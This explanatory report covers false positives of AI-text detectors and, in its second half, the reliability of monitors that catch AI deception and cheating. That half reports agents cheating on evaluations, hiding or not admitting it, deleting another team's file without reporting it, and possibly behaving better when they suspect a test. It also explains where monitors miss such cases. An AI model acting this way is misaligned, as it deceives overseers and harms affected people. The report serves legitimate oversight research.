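So far, every text has counted as either human or AI. Suppose a student drafts an essay in clumsy English and asks a chatbot to improve the wording. Flagging the essay is correct if the detector is supposed to find text that a model worded, but a false positive if it is supposed to find students who did not do their own work. Geng and Poibeau point out that researchers have no consistent definition of the text they are trying to detect. Polygraph screening has a similar problem when people disagree about what counts as a security violation.

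A detector's measured false positive rate can depend heavily on whether AI-polished human writing is labeled as human or AI. Karr and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to improve the prose of the abstracts from 2013–2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Pangram's 64% is its sensitivity if the polished abstracts count as AI text, but its false positive rate if they count as human.

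AI polishing could greatly change a detector's error rate in practice. Suppose a course allows students to polish their work with AI, and a fifth of the permitted essays have been polished. If Pangram flagged 64% of those and none of the others, its false positive rate would be about 13%. Simple grammar correction would perhaps cause fewer flags, because Karr and colleagues' instructions allowed the model to rewrite more freely.

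Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap on false positives would let lightly assisted writing pass. Karr and colleagues tried several thresholds on the polished versions of recent abstracts. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share it flagged only from 85% to 80%. A much stricter threshold might help more, but Pangram would then also miss more text that AI had written from scratch.

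Some detectors can also label writing as mixed, but this verdict is less reliable than a plain verdict of AI. The applicants' essays that Isley and colleagues studied were written before ChatGPT, so every "mixed" verdict was presumably wrong. When they counted these verdicts as flags, Pangram's false positive rate rose from 0.1% or less to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays. By that count, Pangram falsely flagged at least one essay from 6–12% of applicants, depending on the year. A university that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating therefore can't rely on the much lower rates in the table.

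Estimates of how much of a text is AI-written can also be inaccurate. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Turnitin may have overstated minor AI use and understated heavy use in Atamhenwan's experiment. MercoPress reports that Turnitin hides exact scores between 1% and 19% because low scores are more likely to mislead.

Texts that mix human and AI writing are hard to measure partly because people and models can take turns every few sentences. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* describes an earlier experiment on 1,445 such texts. In almost half of them, the average stretch by one author was three sentences or fewer. The best method for separating the human and AI parts scored 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the true authorship.

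Better measurement would not settle how to label work that people create with AI's help. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) calls the choice between human and AI a false dichotomy because it leaves out such work. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, adds that investigators can no longer easily assume that one person wrote a document without a machine.

*IdeaLens* (2026) takes a more promising approach by classifying the source of a text's ideas separately from the source of its wording. It distinguishes a person's ideas written up by a model from a model's ideas written up by a person. Only the first would be allowed in a course that permits AI polishing but forbids AI-generated ideas, while a writing course might allow only the second.

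## Are non-native English writers flagged more often?

In early 2023, AI-text detectors flagged non-native English writers far more often than native ones, and some free or lesser-known detectors still do. The best commercial products now seem to show little or no difference between the two groups on texts of 300 words or more, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

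### The 2023 study

The concern comes mainly from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's open-source GPT-2 detector. The paper compared 91 essays for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), taken from a Chinese educational forum, with 88 essays by American eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14). The TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them.

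On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, we would expect all seven to flag about three of the essays at most. The detectors probably shared a weakness, so a teacher who checked one detector's verdict against another's would have learned less than it seemed.

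The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, so their wording was more predictable. People who know fewer English words tend to use common ones, and so do language models.

To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. They also asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

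Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that the study still counted essays as human after an AI had reworded them. This is a fair criticism for the American essays, since the detectors may have been correctly flagging ChatGPT's rewording. But it makes the TOEFL result more striking, because the detectors became much less likely to flag those essays after ChatGPT had reworded them.

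Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 31 college admissions essays, and some detectors flagged all of them. After ChatGPT rewrote the essays in more literary language, no detector flagged more than 13%. An honest English learner with a small vocabulary could therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who asked a chatbot for a fancier essay.

### What the comparison left open

The small sample, which is the usual complaint about this study, can't explain a gap of 56 percentage points. With 91 essays, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

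A more serious problem is that the two groups differed in much more than language. One group was preparing for an English test and the other was American schoolchildren, and they answered different questions for different purposes. Essays on a test-preparation forum may also contain memorized stock phrases, which would make them easier to predict. And we can learn little about people whose first language is Spanish or Arabic from essays on one Chinese website.

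Liang and colleagues made one comparison between more similar writers, using 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for the reviewers' ratings. The result was only just significant (p = 0.033), and it concerns how predictable the abstracts were, not how often detectors flagged them.

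The study also tested products as they were in March 2023. Most of them relied on GPT-2, and Liang and colleagues warned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently.

### Vocabulary, mistakes and editing

Non-native writing isn't always more predictable. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared 450 Czech essays by foreign learners with 450 by Czech schoolchildren and found the learners' essays harder to predict. Al Ali and colleagues explain that a small vocabulary makes a text more predictable but mistakes make it less so, and that Czech has many word endings, which create more opportunities for mistakes than there are in English.

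None of the three detectors they tested was consistently biased against learners of Czech. A detector they had trained themselves seemed biased at one point, when it wrongly flagged 48% of the learners' essays and only 28% of the schoolchildren's. They then noticed that the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that the detector apparently treated as a sign of human writing. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector wrongly flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays. Any study that takes its two groups of texts from different sources could make a similar mistake.

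Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each manuscript with an edited version of itself. Native English speakers at the editing company Wordvice had corrected the grammar and wording of the manuscripts, which were by non-native authors. The company's rules did not allow editors to have AI rewrite anything. The author and content therefore stayed the same while the language changed.

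If detectors simply penalized non-native English, editing should have reduced false positives. It did for some detectors and had the opposite effect on others. These are the results for manuscripts from before ChatGPT:

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
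| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

MAGE and RADAR were trained on texts labeled human or AI, while the other three use the probabilities that language models assign to words. Park and colleagues suggest that editing may make a text more predictable, which fits the Czech finding about mistakes. Heavier editing generally had a larger effect. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of the manuscripts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth.

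A student who pays for proofreading may therefore look less suspicious to one detector and more suspicious to another. But the study can't tell us whether non-native writers get more false positives than native ones, because it included no manuscripts by native speakers. The changes are also more reliable than the percentages themselves. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a common scale and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them, and a different conversion would have given different rates. (Another table in the paper gives somewhat different percentages, but the first four detectors change in the same direction.)

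### Turnitin's reply

Turnitin's detector was not among the seven. According to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said the company had trained the detector on writing by multilingual students, so it shouldn't have the same bias.

In October 2023, Turnitin published its own test, which used three public collections of human writing. It sampled up to 2,000 texts for each combination of native or non-native writers and short (150–300 words) or long (300 words or more) texts.

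Among the long texts, Turnitin found no significant difference between the groups. Emi reports false positive rates of 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers. With 2,000 texts in each group, the true rate for non-native writers could be between 0.6 percentage points lower and 0.8 points higher than the rate for native writers. This rules out a gap close to the one found in 2023, but the false positive rate for non-native writers might still be 50% higher than that for native writers.

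Among the short texts, the gap was larger and the false positive rate was significantly above Turnitin's 1% target. The company had already stopped scoring texts under 300 words because its detector made too many errors on them.

Turnitin's results don't contradict those of Liang and colleagues. According to Turnitin, all 91 TOEFL essays were under 150 words, shorter than anything in its own test. In a text that short, a learner's plain wording may affect the verdict more.

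The test is also limited as evidence about university writing, because most of the non-native texts were short persuasive or informative pieces, much like secondary-school essays. Turnitin could not find comparable public collections of full-length university work by native and non-native writers.

### Detectors built for one exam

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, published a different kind of reply in 2024. Jiang, an ETS research scientist, and three co-authors trained detectors to recognize GRE essays written by ChatGPT, and the detectors were close to 100% accurate. According to Emi, the study included about 2,000 samples by non-native speakers and found no bias against them.

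Emi says that these detectors used perplexity as one of their features. If so, using perplexity doesn't by itself make a detector unfair. A detector trained on many essays by non-native writers can learn that plain wording is common among them, and it can combine perplexity with other signs.

But ETS had an easier task than a university does. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) points out that a standardized test has fixed questions, a time limit and supervised conditions, and that the testing company has many genuine answers to learn from. Teachers set new questions every term and don't know how their students wrote the answers. The ETS study shows that it's possible to build a fair detector for a particular exam, but it didn't test any of the products universities buy.

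### The same 91 essays, three years later

The TOEFL essays have become a standard test for detectors. The table shows how several detectors have done on them.

| Detector | Version tested | Who reported the result | TOEFL essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven detectors | March 2023 | Liang and colleagues | 61% |
| GPTZero | Late 2023 | Emi and Spero, of its competitor Pangram | 7.7% |
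| Pangram | Early 2024 | Emi and Spero, its makers | 0% |
| Plagramme | 2025 | Al Ali and colleagues | 23% |
| GPTZero 5.0 | November 2026 | GPTZero, its maker | 0% |

(Emi and Spero note that GPTZero's 7.7% falls to 1.1% if the label "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag.)

The only recent result in the table from outside the industry is the worst one. Al Ali and colleagues found that Plagramme, a commercial detector, flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Predictability doesn't explain this gap, because Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were. Other differences between the two sets of essays may explain it, but nobody outside the company can see how Plagramme classifies text.

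The perfect scores are encouraging, but a detector with a true error rate of about 3% could also make no errors on 91 essays. The essays have been public since 2023, and every company knows that critics will ask about them. Emi and Spero kept them out of Pangram's training data, but a company can still choose a version of its detector that does well on a famous test.

The companies have also reported much larger tests. Emi ran Pangram on 25,021 texts by English learners, including the 91 TOEFL essays, and it wrongly flagged eight of them, or 0.03%. He says this is not significantly higher than Pangram's general false positive rate of 0.01%. But at that rate, we would expect two or three false flags, and eight or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Pangram may therefore wrongly flag English learners more often than other writers, unless several of the eight texts came from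 the same writer, but the rate is very low either way.

GPTZero reports no false positives in 13,461 texts by non-native writers, all at least 300 words long. It also tested 914 essays by English learners in American schools and 8,984 by their classmates, and again flagged none. With only 914 essays, the true false positive rate for the English learners could still be as high as about 0.3%.

### Evidence from outside the companies

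The best independent evidence about current products comes from Isley and colleagues, who tested them on admissions essays written before ChatGPT. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had taken an English-proficiency test. These applicants had all answered the same questions for the same purpose, unlike the two groups in the 2023 study.

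But GPTZero flagged hardly any of these essays, so the study had very few mistakes to compare and could have missed a modest gap between the groups. Applicants to American graduate programs also tend to write better English than people in their first year of learning it.

Free detectors do worse. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open-source detectors on about 8,000 essays from American school writing assessments, half of them by English learners. The students were much more alike than the two groups in the 2023 study. These are the shares of human essays that the detectors wrongly flagged:

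| Detector | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

All four flagged learners more often, although the gaps were far smaller than in 2023. None of these detectors would be fit for use on native speakers either. GPTZero says that it made no errors on texts of 300 words or more from the same collection, so the choice of detector seems to matter much more than the writer's first language. (Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, the parent company of Grammarly, which has its own AI-text detector.)

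*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites another 2026 comparison, by Stowe and colleagues, in which sixteen detection systems labeled English learners' essays as AI more often than other writers' essays. It also criticizes studies of unfairness for looking only at attributes of the writer, such as language or dialect. If learners write under tighter time limits or on narrower questions than the comparison group, those conditions might explain part of the gap.

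Reviews don't always distinguish between good and bad detectors. Mikros, for example, lists high false positive rates for non-native writers as a limitation of current detection techniques in general. Many free detectors do have this problem, but the evidence we have suggests that GPTZero and Pangram don't, at least for longer texts. For short texts, the evidence that these two products are fair comes mainly from the companies' own tests.

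### More flags do not always mean more errors

International students' work may be flagged more often because they use AI more, so a higher flag rate alone doesn't show that a detector is biased. Someone who finds English hard has more to gain from a chatbot's help. In the most recent admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The detector had shown no such gap in errors before ChatGPT, so most of this difference probably reflects real AI use.

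This makes reports from universities hard to interpret. Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* says the university switched off Turnitin's detector in September 2023, after several months of use, partly because false positives were particularly common among students whose first language was not English. The university may have been right about this, especially if the flagged work was short, but false positives are hard to count in current coursework.

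Teachers can also create a gap, even with a detector that falsely flags native and non-native writers at the same rate. Emi warns that a teacher who distrusts non-native students may check their work more often. If a teacher runs every international student's essay through the detector but only a fifth of the other essays, an honest international student is five times as likely as other honest students to be falsely flagged.

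### Autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have also said that people or detectors mistook their writing for AI. Some blame a formal or formulaic style. Chambers and Kelley tested this claim on about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and general forums with similar kinds of posts. They used only OpenAI's GPT-2 detector from 2019.

The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It flagged shorter posts more often, and posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 longer posts, each cut to 300 words. This time the detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others. In a statistical model that adjusted for features such as sentence length and predictability, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

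Predictable wording can't explain the gap, because posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others. Their sentence lengths also varied slightly more, which is supposed to be a sign of human writing. Chambers and Kelley don't know what the detector was reacting to.

The topic of the posts might explain the gap, since people on autism forums write about autism and the study did not match the two sets of posts by topic. Chambers and Kelley also couldn't confirm who was autistic. They argue that this probably hides part of the true gap, since the general forums must include some autistic people and the autism forums some people who aren't. Their argument is reasonable, but such mixing wouldn't correct for a difference in topic. Some of the posts were also recent enough that AI could have written them.

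Even if the gap is real, it is about five posts in a thousand. The type of writing seems to matter far more. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged under 2% of these Reddit posts but 93% of the pre-ChatGPT manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. We can therefore infer little from the Reddit result about how often the detector would wrongly flag an autistic student's essay, and nothing about newer products.

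Some evidence covers students with disabilities in general, but it doesn't separate autistic students from the rest. In tests by Basu and colleagues, E5-small wrongly flagged 81% of essays by students with disabilities and 63% of those by other students, but ZipPy wrongly flagged 74% and 85%, respectively. GPTZero reports no false positives in 1,172 essays by students with disabilities.

### What a tenfold gap does to a flag

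Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays submitted by native speakers and 1,000 submitted by non-native speakers. In each group, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector flags 90 of those. Its false positive rate is 1% for native speakers and 10% for non-native speakers.

Among the native speakers, the detector correctly flags 90 AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 91% of its flags are correct. Among the non-native speakers, it also correctly flags 90 AI-generated essays but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 human essays, so only half of its flags are correct. The report on each essay looks the same for both groups, so it doesn't show that a flag is less reliable for a non-native speaker.

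How much a tenfold gap matters depends on the lower of the two rates. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| False positive rate, native | False positive rate, non-native | Correct flags, native | Correct flags, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 50% |

If a detector is as accurate as Pangram's makers say theirs is, nearly all its flags would be correct for both groups, even if its false positive rate were ten times as high for one group as for the other. With the average false positive rates that Liang and colleagues found in 2023, 5% for native speakers and 61% for non-native speakers, about 66% of the flags on native speakers' essays would be correct, compared with only 14% of those on non-native speakers' essays.

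These figures assume that both groups use AI equally often. If AI had instead written 300 of the 1,000 essays by non-native speakers, a detector with a 10% false positive rate for this group would correctly flag 270 essays and wrongly flag 70, so 79% of its flags would be correct. The detector would look much fairer, but an honest non-native student would still have a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged on each essay, ten times the risk for an honest native speaker.

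## How reliable are automated monitors of AI misbehavior?

In tests, the best automated monitors catch most lies by AI systems while raising few false alarms. But researchers staged most of those lies, and they often can't be sure that the system was trying to deceive anyone. And where misbehavior is rare, most alarms will be false, as in polygraph screening. Their main advantage over the polygraph is that people can check many alarms by reading a record of what the AI system did.

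### Detecting lies from a model's activations

*Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues, reports some of the best published results for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. According to Cundy and Gleave, those probes reached an accuracy index of up to 0.99 and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. By comparison, the median index in the polygraph laboratory studies was 0.86.

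Cundy and Gleave's own probe did about as well. They trained it on 5% of about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers written by language models, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy index rose with the size of the probed model, from 0.981 for the smallest of four to 0.995 for the largest.

Even an index this high leaves a difficult choice of threshold. These are the results for the model that Cundy and Gleave used most:

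| False positive rate | Lies caught |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 68% |
| 1% | about 91% |
| over 10% | 99% |

The probe easily separates most lies from honest answers, but a few lies score so low that any threshold that catches them also flags a tenth of the honest answers.

The figure in the top row is uncertain. Cundy and Gleave set their thresholds on only about 300 examples, which is too few to set a false alarm rate of 0.1% precisely, because a single false alarm means a rate of at least 0.3%. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the sensitivity at the 0.1% rate closer to 50%.

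All these figures also describe an easy case, because the probe was tested on lies from the same source as those it was trained on. Cundy and Gleave expect that a developer would often have to train a probe on one kind of lie and use it on another, and they cite evidence that probes carry over "to a moderate extent". They also found that their probe relied partly on how an answer was worded, which suggests it had learned something besides deception.

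### Checking what agents did

Cheating is easier for monitors to see. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests how well AI agents can find and exploit security flaws in simulated computer systems. Each task has rules about what the agent may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language-model monitor that read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and flagged actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Typical examples were searching the internet for the solution and attacking a system that was not the target.

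AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. That estimate will be too low if people and the monitor both miss some kind of cheating, because the test can cover only the kinds that people noticed. Every model in the study tried to cheat in some runs, and AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums because the monitor may still miss cases.

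The US standards agency NIST used a similar tool to search old records of AI tests, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. This removes false positives from the results but doesn't show whether the tool missed any cheating. To measure sensitivity, people also have to read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. If one unflagged run in 1,000 contains cheating, a reviewer would need to read about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

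Reading every record can produce a very different estimate of how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis presents the two earlier figures as serious underestimates. They may be, but NIST's figure is a share of all records, including failed attempts, and its records were older, so it is unclear from these numbers how much of the gap is cheating that the earlier audits missed.

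In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human reviewers and language-model judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent exploits one. This gives researchers solid ground truth, much as a mock theft does in a polygraph study. However, the test covers only the planted loopholes, so an agent that finds a different one may go unnoticed.

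Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for monitoring it. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence, because they often cheated without discussing it. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, adjusts how much reasoning it writes at each step, and it rarely wrote any for the step where it cheated. Reasoning that does mention cheating can be very informative. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway.

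Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI's summary of this work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), argues that monitoring matters all the more because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended.

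### When is a false statement a lie?

A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may be mistaken rather than lying. Liars' Bench, a test set of AI lies that Kretschmar and colleagues built in 2025, counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. To label an example, researchers therefore need to know what the model believes. They usually ask it in a neutral setting and check whether its answer changes when it has a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues describe several ways this method can go wrong.

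A new setting may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Alibaba's Qwen model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to make it say otherwise. By the usual method this counts as a lie, because Gemini correctly says what it is in other conversations. But telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that being told it was Qwen had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its answer was honest, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

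Sometimes the model may take the setting for fiction, and saying false things in fiction isn't lying. In one scenario from an honesty test called MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the US president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, which contradicted the facts it had been given, so MASK would label the answer dishonest. But Gemini also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story.

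This problem affects the best results for probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes partly on a scenario in which the model plays a stock-trading program, trades on an illegal tip, and must explain the trade to its boss. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model that conceals the tip is trying to deceive anyone, since it may have understood the setup as an instruction to play a dishonest trader. Bilal Chughtai co-wrote both papers, so the doubt doesn't come from a rival group.

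A model can also say something false because it is trying to obey. In an early version of one of the Liars' Bench datasets, the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. A wrong answer looks like a deliberate lie to prevent harm. But Google's Gemma model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A liar would hardly announce this. Gemma seems to have wanted to refuse, and the demand for a single letter left it no obvious way to do so. (Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset.)

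Even when a model misleads someone, it may do so out of habit. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then runs out to play. The dog may have a theory about what its owner will think, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. An observer can test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly skeptical. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues most want to detect strategic deception, in which a model says something because of the belief it will create, but researchers lack clear examples of it.

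Cundy and Gleave tried to avoid these problems by narrowly defining a deceptive answer as one that directly contradicts the background information in the prompt. But the model they started from, which its developer had trained to be honest, still gave deceptive answers to about 22% of the prompts. They checked these answers and found that typically the lie was trivial or the prompt said that outsiders had taken over the assistant and were forcing it to lie. The definition makes the examples easy to label, but it doesn't separate deception from role-play.

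Another option is to label deception by what the model writes in its reasoning. If it writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is seldom in doubt. However, any model that deceives without writing down a plan will be labeled honest, so a detector could score perfectly on such a test and still miss every case of this kind. Polygraph field studies that rely on confessions have much the same flaw.

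In a mock-crime study, the crime is staged, but the researchers know who committed it. Most studies of lying by AI systems also use staged cases, but in many of them it is unclear whether the system lied.

Interrogation works, as far as it does, because lying tends to make people nervous. To work at all, a probe similarly needs some pattern in the activations that appears whenever a model deceives, and Smith and colleagues point out that there may not be one. A chess program can repeatedly play the same kind of attack without any part of it representing that attack, because each move comes from a general search for good moves. If deception works like this in language models, a probe could learn to recognize the lies in its training data and fail on new kinds. Better test scores on staged lies won't solve this problem of construct validity.

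### Models that suspect a test

Participants in a mock-crime study know that the crime isn't real. AI models seem increasingly likely to suspect that their tests aren't real either. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the instructions from MASK scenarios and asked whether they would be likely to see such instructions in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of the instructions unconvincing. All but one of the models rated most kinds of MASK scenario as much less plausible than instructions written by real software developers.

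Asking the question is itself a hint that something may be fake, so Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written each set of instructions. It very often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for the MASK scenarios, but seldom did for the real instructions.

Models may also recognize these scenarios as fiction without being asked. Smith and colleagues think models probably do so from the start, and cite as evidence details such as the posture and gaze described in Gemini's reply to the president.

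If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Training data can also make a detector unreliable. If all the lies in the data come from far-fetched scenarios and all the honest answers come from ordinary ones, the detector could score very well by recognizing far-fetched scenarios rather than lies. Similarly, one AI-text detector apparently learned to treat an invisible formatting character in Czech essays as a sign of human writing.

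This evidence needs careful interpretation because, according to Smith and colleagues, it is still unclear whether models are aware of playing a role while they are doing it. A model may also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, so researchers would need to measure whether suspicious models behave any differently.

One alternative is to study unstaged misbehavior. Smith and colleagues think agents are promising for this, because an agent's actions can contradict its words in a way that a chatbot's can't. But unstaged cases are often harder to explain, and current models may not yet deceive strategically in natural settings, which would leave no cases to collect.

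### How many alarms would be true?

Suppose a company monitors a million runs of its AI agents, and an agent seriously misbehaves in one run out of 10,000. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch 90 of the 100 bad runs and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

The same calculation for Cundy and Gleave's probe shows how expensive it is to catch the last few lies. This table assumes that one answer in 10,000 is a lie and that the probe works as well in use as it did in the test:

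| False positive rate | Lies caught out of 100 | False alarms in a million answers | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 1% | 91 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the second row to the third catches eight more lies and adds 90,000 false alarms. (The true cost is slightly higher, since the probe needed a false positive rate above 10% to catch 99%.)

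Nobody knows whether a rate of one in 10,000 is realistic, and it depends heavily on what counts as misbehavior. Sabotage may be much rarer, while minor cheating is far more common, at least in tests. The security startup Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

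The rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows what these rates would mean for a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Cheating rate in the test | True alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are true |
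|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 72 | 9 | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 167 | 8 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 565 | 4 | 99% |

If an engineer switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra and kept the same monitor, its alarms would go from nearly always right to wrong more often than not, even though the monitor had not become any worse. But the monitor's passes would be less reliable for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that cheats most. About 15% of the Gemini 3.8 Flash runs it passed would involve cheating, compared with less than 0.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

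The lowest rates probably rest on very few cases. Twenty-five scenarios run five times each make 125 runs, and 0.8% of those is a single run. Some scenarios seem to have several variants, so the real total is presumably larger. But even if there were 500 runs, with four cases of cheating, the true rate could range from about 0.2% to 2%, and the share of alarms in the top row that are true could range from about 17% to 65%.

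These are also rates in a test, and ordinary use may be quite different. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from a warning that such cheating is a bad sign for more serious work. That may well be right, but a company needs the actual rate for its own tasks to work out how far to trust an alarm.

Public reports of AI misbehavior show what can go wrong but not how often it does. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, had collected 3,607 incidents that users reported online, and rated 3.4% of them as severe. The reports are unverified, a language model sorted them into categories, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each report.

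Even for one model on one set of tasks, the base rate can change with the instructions. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, specified what was prohibited and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. For the monitor in the table above, that drop would reduce the share of alarms that are true from 98% to 89%. A company that improves its agents' behavior should expect a larger share of its alarms to be false.

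### Why a false alarm may matter less

So far, this looks much like polygraph screening. The biggest difference is that alarms are easier to check, because an AI agent's commands are logged, while an employee who fails a screening test often leaves nothing to inspect. If each check takes ten minutes, the company with a million runs could check all 1,090 alarms in about 180 hours. It would find most of the 90 bad runs among them and clear most of the others.

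A second automated check could do part of the work of reviewing alarms. Suppose it confirms 95% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. Out of 1,090 alarms, 90 of them true, it would confirm about 86 true ones and 10 false ones, so about 90% of the remaining alarms would be true. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and two language models that read the same log may well flag the same innocent action.

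Developers can also restart a model from the same point with no memory of the earlier run, whereas a suspect who takes a second polygraph test remembers the first. If a model cheats in 20% of attempts at a task, there is a 99% chance that it will cheat at least once in 20 attempts. Smith and colleagues recommend changing one detail at a time, such as what the model has reason to think its listener knows, to learn whether a false statement depends on that detail.

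A false alarm from a monitor may do little harm. If an alarm only pauses an agent until someone checks the log, a false positive rate of 0.1% delays one harmless run in 1,000. That delay is much less serious than a student's misconduct hearing or an employee's loss of a security clearance. A developer can therefore reasonably accept a monitor even if only 8% of its alarms are true, but a university could not accept that rate in accusations of cheating.

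Checking for cheating takes time, however. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published tests of what models can do, and says this extra work delays its results. Longer runs take more time to read, and more capable agents may cheat in ways that are harder to recognize. In the worst case, cheating can make a test's results unusable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

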